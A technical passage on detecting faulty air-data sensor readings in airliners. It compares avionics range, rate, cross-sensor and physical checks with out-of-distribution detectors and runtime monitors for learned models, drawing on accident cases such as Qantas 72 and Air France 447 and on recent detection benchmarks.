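Maintenance records also need careful reading, because a detected fault can look like a false alarm. In January 2005, engineers reset the Malaysia Airlines 777's system after a message about invalid navigation data and found no faults. The ADIRU already contained a failed accelerometer and a failed processor. Nothing links these failures to the message, but they show that a clean test after a reset did not mean the unit was healthy.

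Engineers can better test a check by running it on recordings from many ordinary flights and examining each alarm to see whether it was real. To estimate how many faults the check misses, they also have to examine a random sample of flights without alarms. If they found no faults in 3,000 of these flights, and their examination was reliable, they could be 95 per cent confident that the check had missed a fault on fewer than about one in 1,000 flights without alarms.

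## How learned models detect unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector scores how well each input fits the training data and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The checks in earlier sections instead compare a reading with readings from other sensors or with a physical formula that an engineer chose.

### Why the output stays confident

A classifier is a network that chooses among a fixed set of classes. It calculates one number, called a logit, for each class, and the softmax function turns the logits into shares:

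p(c) = exp(z(c)) / Σ exp(z(j))

Here z(c) is the logit for class c, and the sum runs over all classes. The shares always add up to 1, so a network trained only on cats and dogs has to divide its confidence between "cat" and "dog" even when the picture shows an airplane. Li, Lu and colleagues point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that the split can be very lopsided if the airplane has a feature that separates cats from dogs.

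A model's confidence can even grow as inputs move away from its training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf showed this for ReLU networks, a common type whose units replace negative values with zero, in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018). Such a network divides the space of inputs into regions and applies a linear formula, Vx + a, within each one. As an input x is multiplied by an increasingly large number t, the result eventually stays in one region, and the gaps between the logits then usually grow in proportion to t. With two classes and a gap of 0.5t, for example, the confidence is 73 per cent at t = 2 and 99.995 per cent at t = 20.

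Image pixels have a limited range, which limits this effect. A network that estimates a quantity such as airspeed also extrapolates in a straight line, and usually gives no confidence figure at all. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) describes one remedy for classifiers, which is to add an extra class that dominates far from the training data.

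### Scores from the network's output

The simplest detector, from 2016, uses the largest softmax share, max p(c), and raises an alarm when it is low. The energy score, from 2020, uses the logits before softmax rescales them:

E(x) = −log Σ exp(z(c))

An input with high energy counts as unfamiliar. Logits of 10 and 0 give a softmax confidence of 99.995 per cent and an energy of about −10. Logits of 2 and −8 give the same confidence but an energy of about −2. Energy therefore reflects the overall size of the logits, which softmax discards.

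Both scores depend on the logits of a network trained to choose between known classes. Li and colleagues object that doubt about which class an input belongs to is different from doubt about whether it belongs to any of them. The network gives an uncertain answer for a photograph containing two familiar objects, but it can give a confident answer for an unfamiliar object.

### Distance and reconstruction

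Just before the logits, a network calculates a list of intermediate values called features. The Mahalanobis score, from 2018, measures how far an input's features e(x) are from the average μ(c) of the nearest class:

D²(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ(c))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ(c))

In this formula Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. Including it makes the score sensitive to unusual combinations of ordinary values. Suppose the only features are airspeed and angle of attack, measured in standard deviations from their averages, with a correlation of −0.9 because slower aircraft need larger angles. An airspeed one deviation low with an angle one deviation high gives a D² of about 1. The same airspeed with an angle one deviation low gives a D² of 20. If healthy readings follow a bell curve, about one in 22,000 would score that high.

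A network's own features may be much less helpful. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. The features for dogs overlapped with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis score separated familiar from unfamiliar pictures barely better than chance. Keeping only the most useful features improved the score, but the features that worked best for detecting one kind of unfamiliar picture made the score worse at detecting others.

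Reconstruction error comes from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input into a few numbers and rebuild it:

R(x) = ‖x − g(h(x))‖²

where h compresses the input and g rebuilds it. A large error suggests a pattern that was missing from the training data. The weakness is that some strange inputs are easy to rebuild. A signal stuck at one value, for example, takes only one number to describe.

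### Ensembles and conformal tests

An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately for the same task. For M networks, one measure of their disagreement is

I(x) = H(average of the p's) − (1/M) Σ H(pₘ)

where pₘ holds the class shares from network m, and H is entropy, −Σ p(c) log p(c), which is highest when the shares are equal. If one network gives 99 per cent to the first of two classes and another gives 99 per cent to the second, the score is 0.64. If both give 50 per cent to each class, the score is zero, because they agree that the case is ambiguous. For networks that estimate a quantity, the variance of their estimates serves the same purpose.

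More training data can make an ensemble worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. As familiar examples accumulate, the networks learn similar functions and may then produce similar outputs for unfamiliar inputs too. Li and colleagues found this effect in a three-class test, using a statistical approximation instead of separate networks.

A conformal test turns any of these scores into a false-alarm guarantee. Engineers set aside n familiar inputs that they did not use in training and calculate a score aᵢ for each, with higher scores meaning more unusual. For a new input x with score a(x), they then calculate

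p-value = (1 + number of aᵢ that are at least a(x)) / (n + 1)

If 9 of 999 stored scores are at least as high as the new one, the p-value is 0.01. An alarm that goes off at p-values of 0.05 or less will do so for at most 5 per cent of familiar inputs on average, however the data are distributed. This guarantee requires new familiar inputs to be exchangeable with the stored ones, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistics. It does not ensure that the alarm will detect unfamiliar inputs, since even a random score would satisfy it.

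### Measuring a detector

The false-alarm rate is the share of familiar inputs that trigger the detector, and the detection rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs that do. Many papers report FPR@95, the false positive rate at a 95 per cent true positive rate. "Positive" usually means familiar here, so FPR@95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector misses when its false-alarm rate is 5 per cent.

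AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises all thresholds at once. The curve plots detection rate against false-alarm rate, and the area under it equals

P(s(familiar) > s(unfamiliar)) + ½ P(the two scores are equal)

where s is a score that is higher for more familiar inputs and each pair is drawn at random. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100 per cent and a random one 50.

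Performance at a particular threshold can differ greatly even when AUROCs are similar. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) reports best AUROCs of 83.3 and 84.2 per cent on two sets of unfamiliar images. At a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the best detectors missed 48 per cent of the first set and 65 per cent of the second.

AUROC also does not reflect how rare unfamiliar inputs are. If one input in 10,000 is unfamiliar and a detector has a 95 per cent detection rate and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, only about one alarm in 530 would be genuine. For rare events, *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) recommends the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects the share of alarms that are correct.

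### 4,500 false alarms an hour

A detector that checks 25 samples a second checks 90,000 an hour. At a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, it would raise 4,500 false alarms an hour.

Requiring an alarm to last one second before it counts would remove nearly all false alarms if successive samples were independent, but false alarms tend to persist, as disagreements between vanes do.

Suppose each false alarm has a 95 per cent chance of being followed by another at the next sample. The 4,500 alarms then come in about 225 runs, averaging 20 samples each. About 29 per cent of the runs last at least 25 samples, which leaves 66 confirmed false alarms an hour. A five-second confirmation time would still leave one about every two and a half hours, and the automation could be using bad data for those five seconds.

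The other option is a stricter threshold. With a one-second confirmation time and the same clustering, the false-alarm rate per sample would have to be about one in 1.3 million to limit confirmed false alarms to one in 1,000 hours. Rozumnyi and colleagues used 48,365 familiar images, which is a large test set for the field but far too small to measure such a rate. A detection rate measured at 5 per cent false alarms is also a poor guide to performance at such a strict threshold.

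A conformal test has the same problem. Its 5 per cent false-alarm rate is an average over many inputs, and successive samples from one flight are not a random selection from all flights. A flight through harmless but unusual weather might set off the alarm for an hour, while most other flights have no false alarms.

Tests of detectors for control systems need to use continuous data and measure how long detection takes. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) compares eight detectors on nine kinds of fault in a simulated lunar lander. Corrupted observations were easy to detect, but changes in how the lander responded to its controls were harder. The strongest detector for those changes involved a trade-off with detection delay.

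### When detection cannot be learned

A detector learns from familiar data but has to work on unfamiliar data that its designers have never had. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) examined when this is possible, and Fang, Li and colleagues extended the results in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). They call detection learnable if some algorithm, given enough familiar data, gets as close as desired to the lowest error that its family of functions allows. The same algorithm has to do this for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration.

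Their first impossibility result concerns overlap, where the same input can be either familiar or unfamiliar. If a share α of inputs is unfamiliar, learning requires that

best error on the mixture = (1 − α) × best error on familiar inputs + α × best error on unfamiliar inputs

Accepting every input gives no errors on familiar ones, and rejecting every input gives none on unfamiliar ones, so the right-hand side can be zero. The left-hand side is above zero because no single rule is always right about an input that could be either familiar or unfamiliar. The best compromise depends on α, which cannot be determined from the training data. A vane frozen at a normal cruise angle poses this problem if the detector receives only the vane's reading.

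Removing the overlap is not enough. Fang and colleagues prove that detection still cannot be learned when three conditions hold together:

- For every possible input, the family of functions includes one that would reject it.
- The family has a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of flexibility.
- Its functions can accept infinitely many inputs.

Roughly, any finite set of examples leaves gaps, and unfamiliar data could lie in any of them. When familiar and unfamiliar data don't overlap, ordinary fully connected networks can learn to tell them apart only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital sensors technically meet that condition, but they can produce far too many combinations of readings for a training set to cover.

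Detection becomes possible under narrower assumptions. When there are only finitely many possible distributions of familiar data, detection is learnable if and only if one function can be nearly optimal both on the familiar data and on every kind of unfamiliar data that might accompany it. Fang and colleagues conclude that "we should not expect a universally working OOD [out-of-distribution] detection algorithm".

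Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They let the amount of data needed depend on the distribution, with no fixed limit across all distributions. A lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is still not enough to make detection learnable, which disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. But detection is learnable if a gap of at least a known width τ separates the two. A detector can then safely accept anything within τ of a training example.

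A learned model may need an enormous number of examples to detect faulty readings by the gap between them and healthy ones. If each of ten measurements has a range ten times as wide as that gap, a grid with cells one gap wide has 10 billion cells. Real flight data occupy only a small part of this grid, because speed, weight and angle of attack are related. A slowly drifting sensor is a worse problem because its readings start among the healthy ones, with no gap between them.

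### Why strange inputs can look likely

A density model estimates p(x), how concentrated the training data are around an input x. An alarm that goes off when p(x) is low can detect some unfamiliar inputs but miss others. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained several types of density model on pictures of things such as dogs, trucks and horses. The models assigned higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to the kinds of pictures they were trained on.

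One explanation is that the point of highest density can be very unlike a typical example. Take 100 independent measurements, each following a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The density is highest where all 100 are exactly zero, about e⁵⁰ times higher than at a typical point. Yet real samples almost never come near that point and are usually at a distance of about 10 from it. An input with every measurement stuck at its average would therefore get the highest possible likelihood. In a 2019 paper, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick and colleagues proposed testing whether an input's likelihood is typical, which can also reject inputs whose likelihood is too high.

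*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that the likelihood a model assigns to an image tends to fall as the image becomes more complex, so simple images get high likelihoods even when they are unfamiliar. The paper's score, which corrects for complexity, detected unfamiliar images about as well as the best methods of the time, or better.

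Li and colleagues make a more basic objection. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is unfamiliar depends on a ratio:

P(unfamiliar | x) ∝ p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x)

A detector can judge whether an input is unfamiliar by dividing its probability density under unfamiliar data by its density under familiar data. A density model trained on familiar data supplies only the denominator. If engineers replace speed with its square as the input, the density changes but the ratio does not. Even a perfect model of familiar data would therefore be an unreliable detector without some assumption about what unfamiliar data look like.

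### Results from 2025 and 2026

Most recent benchmarks use ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested a strong classifier with 21 detectors and report the best one for each set of unfamiliar images:

| Unfamiliar images | Missed at a 5% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Plants | 1.2% |
| NINCO, a set checked for familiar objects | 16.9% |
| Textures | 21.2% |
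| IN1k-OOD | 48.2% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

The last set contains 655 images that ImageNet's makers had wrongly placed in one of the 1,000 classes, so they closely resemble images that belong there. The largest classifier tested, with 6.7 billion parameters, missed 64.4 per cent of them. Newer versions of the Mahalanobis score, which first scale the features to a standard length, were among the strongest detectors.

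Models that match pictures with text did better when the researchers also gave them names of objects outside the 1,000 classes. With names generated by a language model, the best one missed about 51 per cent of the unfamiliar objects. With the objects' correct names, it missed only 6 per cent. This fits the theory well, because most detectors lack information about which unfamiliar inputs might appear.

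Other benchmark results may be too favourable. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, fitted detectors on some unfamiliar images. When the test images came from the same dataset, a linear detector using all the features reached an AUROC of 98.9 per cent on ImageNet and 94.5 per cent on CIFAR-100, a smaller collection. When they came from a dataset not used for fitting, its AUROC fell to 91.7 and 74.7 per cent, because the detector had partly learned to recognise a dataset.

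Lee and Kang's own score needs no unfamiliar examples:

S(x) = log(min d(c)) − log(variance of d(c))

Here d(c) is the squared Mahalanobis distance to class c, and the variance is across classes. Its AUROC was 89.1 per cent on ImageNet and 80.8 per cent on CIFAR-100, where it beat the fitted detector on new datasets by about six points. For aircraft, the lesson is to hold out whole types of fault when testing a detector, because holding out only some recordings of each type would repeat the mistake of testing it on types it had already seen.

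### Novelty or error?

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that a safety monitor should reject outputs for being wrong, not for coming from unfamiliar inputs, because a network can be wrong about familiar inputs and right about unfamiliar ones.

Researchers simulated a perfect novelty detector using the true labels, then counted how many of the network's errors it caught. In most tests with new classes of object, it missed more than 7 per cent of the errors, all on familiar images. When the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones, it missed a larger share and rejected many correct answers. For example, doubling the brightness of one set of images reduced a network's accuracy from 93.7 to 80.4 per cent. A monitor that rejected every brightened image would discard about four correct answers for each error it caught.

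This strongly supports judging monitors by the errors they catch, but it is a weaker argument against novelty detection, because engineers can count errors only on data for which they have the correct answers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that safety claims hold only in a stated context, and that novelty detection can show when a system has left it. An error monitor tuned on known failures may also be unreliable on new kinds of failure, as Lee and Kang's fitted detectors were on new datasets.

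In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) propose using three monitors. One checks the stated operating conditions, one looks for unfamiliar inputs, and one looks for signs of error inside the network or in its output. They classify the softmax, energy and Mahalanobis scores as error monitors because an unusual score could come from either the input or the network's handling of it.

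Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, tested a simpler combination, which accepts an answer only if the input scores high enough for familiarity and the answer scores high enough for likely correctness. Adding the familiarity score helped noticeably when unfamiliar images were very different from the training data, but only marginally when they were similar. Each extra check also adds false alarms. Two independent checks that each reject 5 per cent of familiar inputs would together reject almost 10 per cent.

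## The accident readings put to both kinds of check

Avionics checks compare readings with other sensors and physical limits, while out-of-distribution detectors compare them with training data. Their results can differ because false readings, such as a frozen vane's, sometimes look ordinary, and true readings, such as those from a deep stall, are sometimes missing from ordinary airline recordings.

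The two approaches can also be combined. *Physics-informed machine learning for sensor fault detection with flight test data* (2020) explains that flight tests record too many quantities for engineers to check them all by redundancy or by hand. Its method uses labelled examples to learn a model of the aircraft's motion and rules for recognising sensor faults.

### Five readings and seven checks

The table below applies four avionics checks and three versions of a detector to readings based on the accidents. The answers come from reasoning about published figures, not from running the checks on flight recordings. They rest on these assumptions:

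- A check fires as soon as a reading crosses its limit, even if the reading recovers before the confirmation time ends.
- The range limits are −10 to 30 degrees for angle of attack, 30 to 400 knots for airspeed, and −20 feet for the lowest radio height. The rate limits are 10 degrees, 30 knots and 500 feet per second.
- The cross-sensor check compares sensors of the same kind.
- The physical check uses the lift equation with a 3-degree threshold for angle of attack and airspeed. For radio height, it uses pressure altitude and the elevation of the ground.
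- The detector's training data come from healthy sensors on ordinary flights, from the take-off run to the landing roll. It receives either one reading, the current readings from all sensors, or two minutes of readings from one sensor.

| Check | Two vanes stuck near 4.2° | One vane spikes to 50.6° | Three airspeeds fall together to 97 knots in cruise | One vane reads 21° too high | Radio height jumps to −8 feet |
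|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Rate of change | No | Yes | If fast | No | At the jump |
| Cross-sensor | Rejects the good vane | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Physical model | After a change of speed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Detector, one reading | No | Yes | No | Probably | Probably not |
| Detector, all sensors | After a change of speed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Detector, one sensor over time | Probably | Yes | If fast | Probably | For two minutes |

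The stuck vanes are the hardest case. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) call an erroneous value that lies among the normal ones an "inlier", such as when a scaling error turns an altitude of 20,000 feet into 2,000. A stuck vane also produces erroneous values that lie among normal ones. A detector with two minutes of readings could detect that the vane had stopped moving, but only if it does not score a very steady signal as normal.

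The 50.6-degree spike sets off every check, yet a similar spike caused the Qantas 72 accident. The A330 had a range check with limits of −10 and 30 degrees, but according to the ATSB, the computers applied it only after averaging the readings from two of the three vanes. The average of 50.6 and 2.3 is about 26, which passed. A check on each vane's reading would have caught the spike. A detector trained on ordinary flights would probably have flagged 26 degrees as well, because healthy vanes rarely read that high.

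An airspeed of 97 knots occurs on every take-off, so it is suspicious only in combination with an altitude of 35,000 feet. Separate range checks on speed and altitude miss such combinations. In a similar example from Kaakai and colleagues, a take-off function might accept Mach numbers from zero and altitudes up to 15,000 feet, but Mach zero at 15,000 feet cannot occur because no runway is that high.

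The 21-degree bias also passes the range check. If the true angle is 5 degrees, the vane reads 26, the same as the false average on Qantas 72. Comparing the vanes, or the quantities that depend on them, easily reveals the error. The BEA reports that on a Transavia 737-800 with a faulty right vane, an airspeed disagreement alert came at about the moment the nose lifted for take-off, and alerts about angle of attack and altitude followed during the initial climb. Aerossurance's *AOA Anomalies on Successive Transavia Boeing 737-800 Flights (F-GZHO)* gives the threshold for the airspeed alert as a difference of more than 5 knots for at least 5 seconds. A detector given all the sensors would also receive several odd values, but they should not count as separate evidence because they would all come from one vane.

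A rate check could catch the radio height of −8 feet only at the jump, because the reading is steady afterwards. A comparison with the other altimeter could catch it long after the jump. SKYbrary's *B738, vicinity Amsterdam Netherlands, 2009* notes that the left altimeter's readings had been wrong since the aircraft climbed through about 400 feet after leaving Istanbul. Either a cross-sensor check or a detector given all the sensors could have raised an alarm hours before the approach.

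The physical model and the all-sensor detector match in every column because both use relations between different quantities, though the detector has to learn these from examples instead of getting them from an equation. A detector given two minutes of readings from every sensor would have the most information. But with 25 readings a second from each of ten sensors, each input would contain 30,000 numbers, so gaps in the training data would be an even bigger problem.

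### True readings that look impossible

A check can also reject a true reading. The true angle of attack on Air France 447, above 40 degrees, was outside the A330's range limits, although the false 26 degrees on Qantas 72 was inside them. The range limit mattered less on Air France 447 than the 60-knot rule that silenced the stall warning, because the aircraft had already lost its stall protection by then.

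A detector trained on ordinary flights would probably raise an alarm throughout a deep stall because the aircraft would be in an unfamiliar state, even though the sensors had not failed. If the designers had treated every alarm as a sensor fault, the system would discard the evidence of the stall, as the A330 did.

Physical laws can distinguish an unusual flight state from a faulty sensor only if they still hold in that state, and the lift equation fails in a stall. If the 200-tonne airliner from the earlier example were stalled and falling at a steady 150 knots near sea level, the equation would give an angle of attack of about 12 degrees. A check based on it would therefore reject working vanes that read above 40 degrees.

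The estimate from the aircraft's motion over the ground works better. In wings-level flight, angle of attack is the pitch angle minus the flight path angle. Near the end of Air France 447, the aircraft was falling about as fast as it was moving forwards, so its path sloped down at about 45 degrees. With the nose level, that means an angle of attack of about 45 degrees. A headwind or tailwind of 20 knots would change this by only 5 or 6 degrees. Inertial sensors supply the speeds and the pitch, so this estimate would have supported the vane readings even though the airspeeds were useless.

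The A330 also has a rule that treats extreme attitude readings as real. According to the BEA, when the attitude goes beyond certain limits, such as a bank of more than 125 degrees, the computers switch to a special control law that gives the pilot maximum roll control and stops the automatic trim. The designers expected such readings to be rare but allowed for the possibility that they were true.

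Data can be a poor guide to which rare states are valid. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, tested a way to work out an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a function is meant to work, from recorded examples. Their method places a bell-shaped bump on each recorded state and combines the bumps:

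α(x) = 1 − Π (1 − αᵢ(x))

Here αᵢ(x) is the height of bump i at state x. If two bumps have heights of 0.6 and 0.5 at x and the rest are negligible, α is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A state belongs to the ODD if α reaches a threshold. The researchers set this threshold so that it should exclude at most 10 per cent of new states like the recorded ones.

They tried this on a collision-avoidance system whose true ODD they knew, using 622,110 recorded states for its vertical part and 385,925 for its horizontal part. More than 99 per cent of the test states that the method accepted were inside the ODD, but it excluded 41 per cent of the valid test states for the vertical part and 54 per cent for the horizontal part. The loss on typical flights would be much smaller, because half of the million test states were spread evenly over slightly widened ranges and so included many conditions that aircraft seldom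 meet. The 41 and 54 per cent figures are still the relevant ones for rare but true states.

The method did much better than a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the recorded points. The researchers excluded one region of the vertical system's data and tested both methods on points from it. The convex hull wrongly accepted 55 per cent of these points, while the new method accepted 4.2 per cent. That fell to 0.55 per cent after the new method also received examples from the excluded region.

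Limits set by experts can also exclude valid states. Kaakai and colleagues give a take-off example in which engineers set an upper limit of Mach 0.4, which heavy cargo aircraft can exceed. They recommend analysing inputs rejected in airline service, because these could reveal the mistake, and correcting the ODD where necessary.

### What carries over to learned models

Independent sources matter at least as much for a learned model as for ordinary avionics. For inliers, Kaakai and colleagues suggest cross-checking the model's inputs against dissimilar ones. A detector that receives data from the same frozen vane as the model it protects cannot provide that cross-check, however different its software is.

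A learned detector's alarm would also need timing rules like the A330's. When one vane's reading jumped, the A330's computers held the last good angle for 1.2 seconds, and rejected the source if it stayed wrong for one second. A spike shorter than a second escaped rejection, and if another was present when the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers accepted it. In Airbus's simulations, about 0.4 seconds of the resulting false average reproduced the first pitch-down. A learned detector could have the same gap, so engineers should test it with spikes at many different spacings.

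The A330's timing was safer below 500 feet, where the stall protection waited two seconds before acting. The ATSB explains that a single spiking vane could not trigger it there, because the computers would reject any source that stayed wrong for more than one second. A learned function could likewise wait longer to act than its monitor takes to reject an input. The delay would also slow its reaction to a real emergency, so it does not suit every function.

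The response to an alarm needs as much thought as the detector. If the combined angle on Qantas 72 had gone outside the range limits, the A330 would have changed to alternate law and lost its stall protection. But that protection supplied only 4 of the 10 degrees of elevator movement. The other 6 came from a function that counters a tendency to pitch up at high Mach numbers, which also works in alternate law. During the second pitch-down, when the stall protection dropped out, this function still moved the elevators nose-down. A detector could therefore correctly flag a bad input and still leave a dangerous command in place. Kaakai and colleagues list more direct responses, including replacing the input, blocking the output and switching to another function.

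A learned limit is harder to justify. Engineers can defend the A330's 30-knot rule from physics alone, but a learned limit depends on flight recordings, and unnoticed faults in those recordings can distort it. If engineers had labelled the Transavia 737's earlier flights as healthy, when its vane was already sticking, a detector trained on them could have learned that vanes often stay still. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their method, which keeps unsafe conditions inside the ODD if they appear in the recorded data. Careful selection of training data helps. Guérin and colleagues trained better monitors after removing the examples that the network had got wrong.

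A missing measurement causes a further problem. Kaakai and colleagues describe a take-off function that receives Mach number and altitude but not air temperature. In unusually warm air, both inputs can look normal while the function gives an answer suited to different conditions. A monitor with the same two inputs cannot detect this, and engineers who knew temperature mattered would have included it. Limits on the function's output can catch the resulting errors only when the answer is extreme.

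### Why camera images are harder

An angle of attack of 50.6 degrees is suspicious by itself, but a single pixel value never is, because any shade from black to white can appear in a normal picture. Engineers can't define a useful range for the whole image either. Guérin and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun that new images almost never lie within the region spanned by the training images, even when they come from the same collection. There is also no equation like the one for lift that gives the correct pixels, and the same fog would affect a second camera on the aircraft.

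Dario and colleagues tested their three kinds of monitor on a network that finds the runway in landing images. The ODD monitor used ordinary range checks on the aircraft's position and attitude. For example, the aircraft had to be within 3 nautical miles of the runway, on a path sloping between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees. Only 64 per cent of the original training images met these limits, so the researchers removed the rest. An ODD derived from the unfiltered images would have been much wider than the designers intended.

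The second monitor compared each image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail and number of edges with those of the training images. The third looked for unusual values inside the network. The network made an error on about 20 per cent of the 2,212 test images. Together, the three monitors caught 48 per cent of those errors but also rejected 39 per cent of the images the network had handled correctly. Dario and colleagues consider this loss of availability too great for safety-critical use.

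The monitors gave uneven protection against corrupted images. The ODD monitor could not help, because blur or noise does not change the aircraft's position. With mild random noise, the network was wrong on 32 per cent of the images. The image-statistics monitor caught all of these errors, but only by rejecting nearly every image. With a moderate blur like frosted glass, the network was wrong on 39 per cent, and the same monitor caught only about one error in six, which is worrying for a camera that might ice over. The monitor inside the network did no better on the blurred images, and with severe noise it caught only 6 per cent of the errors.

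Physical checks become possible again after the network has processed the image, because its output describes a real object. At 140 knots and 3 nautical miles from the runway, an aircraft gets about 1.3 per cent closer each second, so the runway should appear about 1.3 per cent wider. A sudden increase of 20 per cent would clearly indicate an error. The system can also calculate the aircraft's position from the runway's place in the image and compare it with satellite navigation or inertial data. The width test would miss a network that steadily tracked a parallel runway, since that runway would also appear to widen at the right rate. The position comparison could catch this mistake if the other position was accurate and did not depend on the camera.

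## Experiments with learned models on faulty flight data

In most experiments on learned models and false readings, researchers choose the faults and add them to healthy data. The same kinds of fault often appear in both training and testing, so a good result shows only that the model can handle the kinds of fault it was trained on. Before Qantas 72, engineers listing possible faults would probably not have included an ADIRU that labelled other quantities as angle of attack.

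### Estimating a reading from other sensors

A neural network can serve as a virtual sensor, estimating airspeed or angle of attack from the remaining sensors. This is a learned form of analytic redundancy. *A Review of Fault Diagnosis Techniques Applied to Aircraft Air Data Sensors* (Lima Lopes, Travé-Massuyès and colleagues, 2024) covers more than 40 papers, 80 per cent of which proposed virtual sensors, either learned or based on physics. Most of the papers on learned methods used simulated data.

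*Deep Learning-Based Airspeed Estimation System for a Commercial Aircraft* used an LSTM, a network that retains information from earlier readings, and reports a typical error of 0.83 knots on fault-free recordings. By comparison, Airbus's digital backup speed is accurate only to within 15 knots. But the researchers looked for inputs that correlate strongly with airspeed, which favours quantities such as Mach number that depend on the same pitot probes. An estimator that used those quantities would fail along with the probes, and a test on fault-free data would not reveal this weakness.

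*Machine Learning–Aided Synthetic Air Data System for Commercial Aircraft* found that in one airline's recordings, airspeed and angle of attack correlated most strongly with stabilizer position. This makes sense in steady flight, where each speed needs its own trim setting, but the correlation can also mislead. On XL Airways 888T, the stabilizer stayed at its nose-up limit while the speed varied by about 100 knots. On Lion Air 610, the false angle-of-attack reading caused the stabilizer to move, so an estimate based on stabilizer position would not have been independent of the fault.

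Methods tested in simulators also tend to perform worse in real flight. In a doctoral dissertation, Brandl describes a neural virtual sensor that was less certain on flight data than on simulated data. Wind is one likely reason, since many of the methods in the 2024 review assume it is constant or changes slowly. The review also calls into question a result from researchers who took their training and validation points from the same flights. Readings a second apart are nearly identical, so a network can do well on such a test by memorizing its training data.

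### Detecting a bad vane or a blocked probe

Mersha, Dai and Hirota (2026), in *Hybrid Kalman filter and physics-informed long short-term memory network*, added faults to recordings from the ATTAS research aircraft. Their system's Kalman filter, which compares each reading with a prediction from a physical model, detected a steadily growing angle-of-attack error within 0.18 seconds. The learned part, an LSTM, replaces the reading if both angle-of-attack vanes fail. It was most accurate when its training objective gave 15 per cent of the weight to agreement with the physical equations and 85 per cent to fit to the data.

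The 0.18 seconds would not apply to every drift. An error growing by 10 degrees per second reaches 1.8 degrees in that time, but one growing by 0.1 degrees per second reaches only 0.018 degrees, which is too small to distinguish from ordinary noise.

*AI for real-time tolerance to critical flight data errors in large aircraft*, which Koopman and Zammit-Mangion (2023) first presented at a conference, describes an earlier system for handling pitot probe faults. The system combines a learned controller with a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to repair corrupted inputs. With a partly blocked probe, it detected the fault in 2.5 seconds on average and reconstructed the airspeed with a typical error below 6 feet per second, or about 3.6 knots. The A330's flight control computers detected the fault on Air France 447 faster, in about a second, but could not supply a replacement airspeed.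 An autoencoder of this type trains on corrupted data, so its training data probably included similar faults.

*Data Fusion and Data-driven Estimation for Air Data Sensors Fault Diagnosis* (Lima Lopes, 2026) describes a method Airbus is developing, which uses estimators trained on about 100 hours of flight tests of a single-aisle airliner. Each sensor has two estimators, one using the other sensors' current readings and one using a sequence of earlier readings. If a measurement differs greatly from the estimate, the system treats the sensor as faulty and uses the estimate instead. The test fault was a simulated iced vane that responded too weakly to changes in angle of attack. The training recordings are realistic, but 100 hours is too little to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even with no false alarms in 100 hours of separate test flights, the true rate could be about three per 100 hours.

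The 2024 review favours methods like this one, which learn how healthy sensors behave. In two of the papers it covers, researchers instead trained networks to recognise a fixed list of five fault types. Lima Lopes and colleagues doubt that any such list can represent the faults an aircraft will meet, because some appear only in service. A method that learns from healthy data needs no list of faults for training, but researchers still have to choose faults to test it on. The review also recommends reporting when false alarms happen as well as how often, because a false alarm during take-off or strong gusts is more disruptive than one in calm cruise.

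### Learned controllers with a false angle of attack

Detection matters less if a controller can fly safely on bad data. Koopman and Zammit-Mangion (2024), in *Enhanced Safety Through AI*, tested whether one could on a simulated A320. They trained a controller for the elevators and engine thrust using reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. They then trained a version against a second network that could shift the angle-of-attack reading by up to 10 degrees in either direction and earned a reward when the aircraft stalled. The controller needed around 150 training steps, or almost 1,300 hours of simulated flight, to overcome these attacks.

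Both versions then had to recover from stalls at four altitudes, return to the original height and gain about 41 knots. The table shows average results.

| Error in the angle-of-attack reading | Time above 15°, trained without faults | Time above 15°, trained with faults | Reached target speed, trained without faults | Reached target speed, trained with faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 s | 10.2 s | 100% | 90% |
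| Random, fixed | 0.5 s | 9.9 s | 87% | 89% |
| Random | 0.7 s | 10.5 s | 90% | 91% |
| Steadily decreasing | 35.2 s | 10.2 s | 0% | 93% |
| Steadily increasing | 35.8 s | 10.5 s | 0% | 91% |

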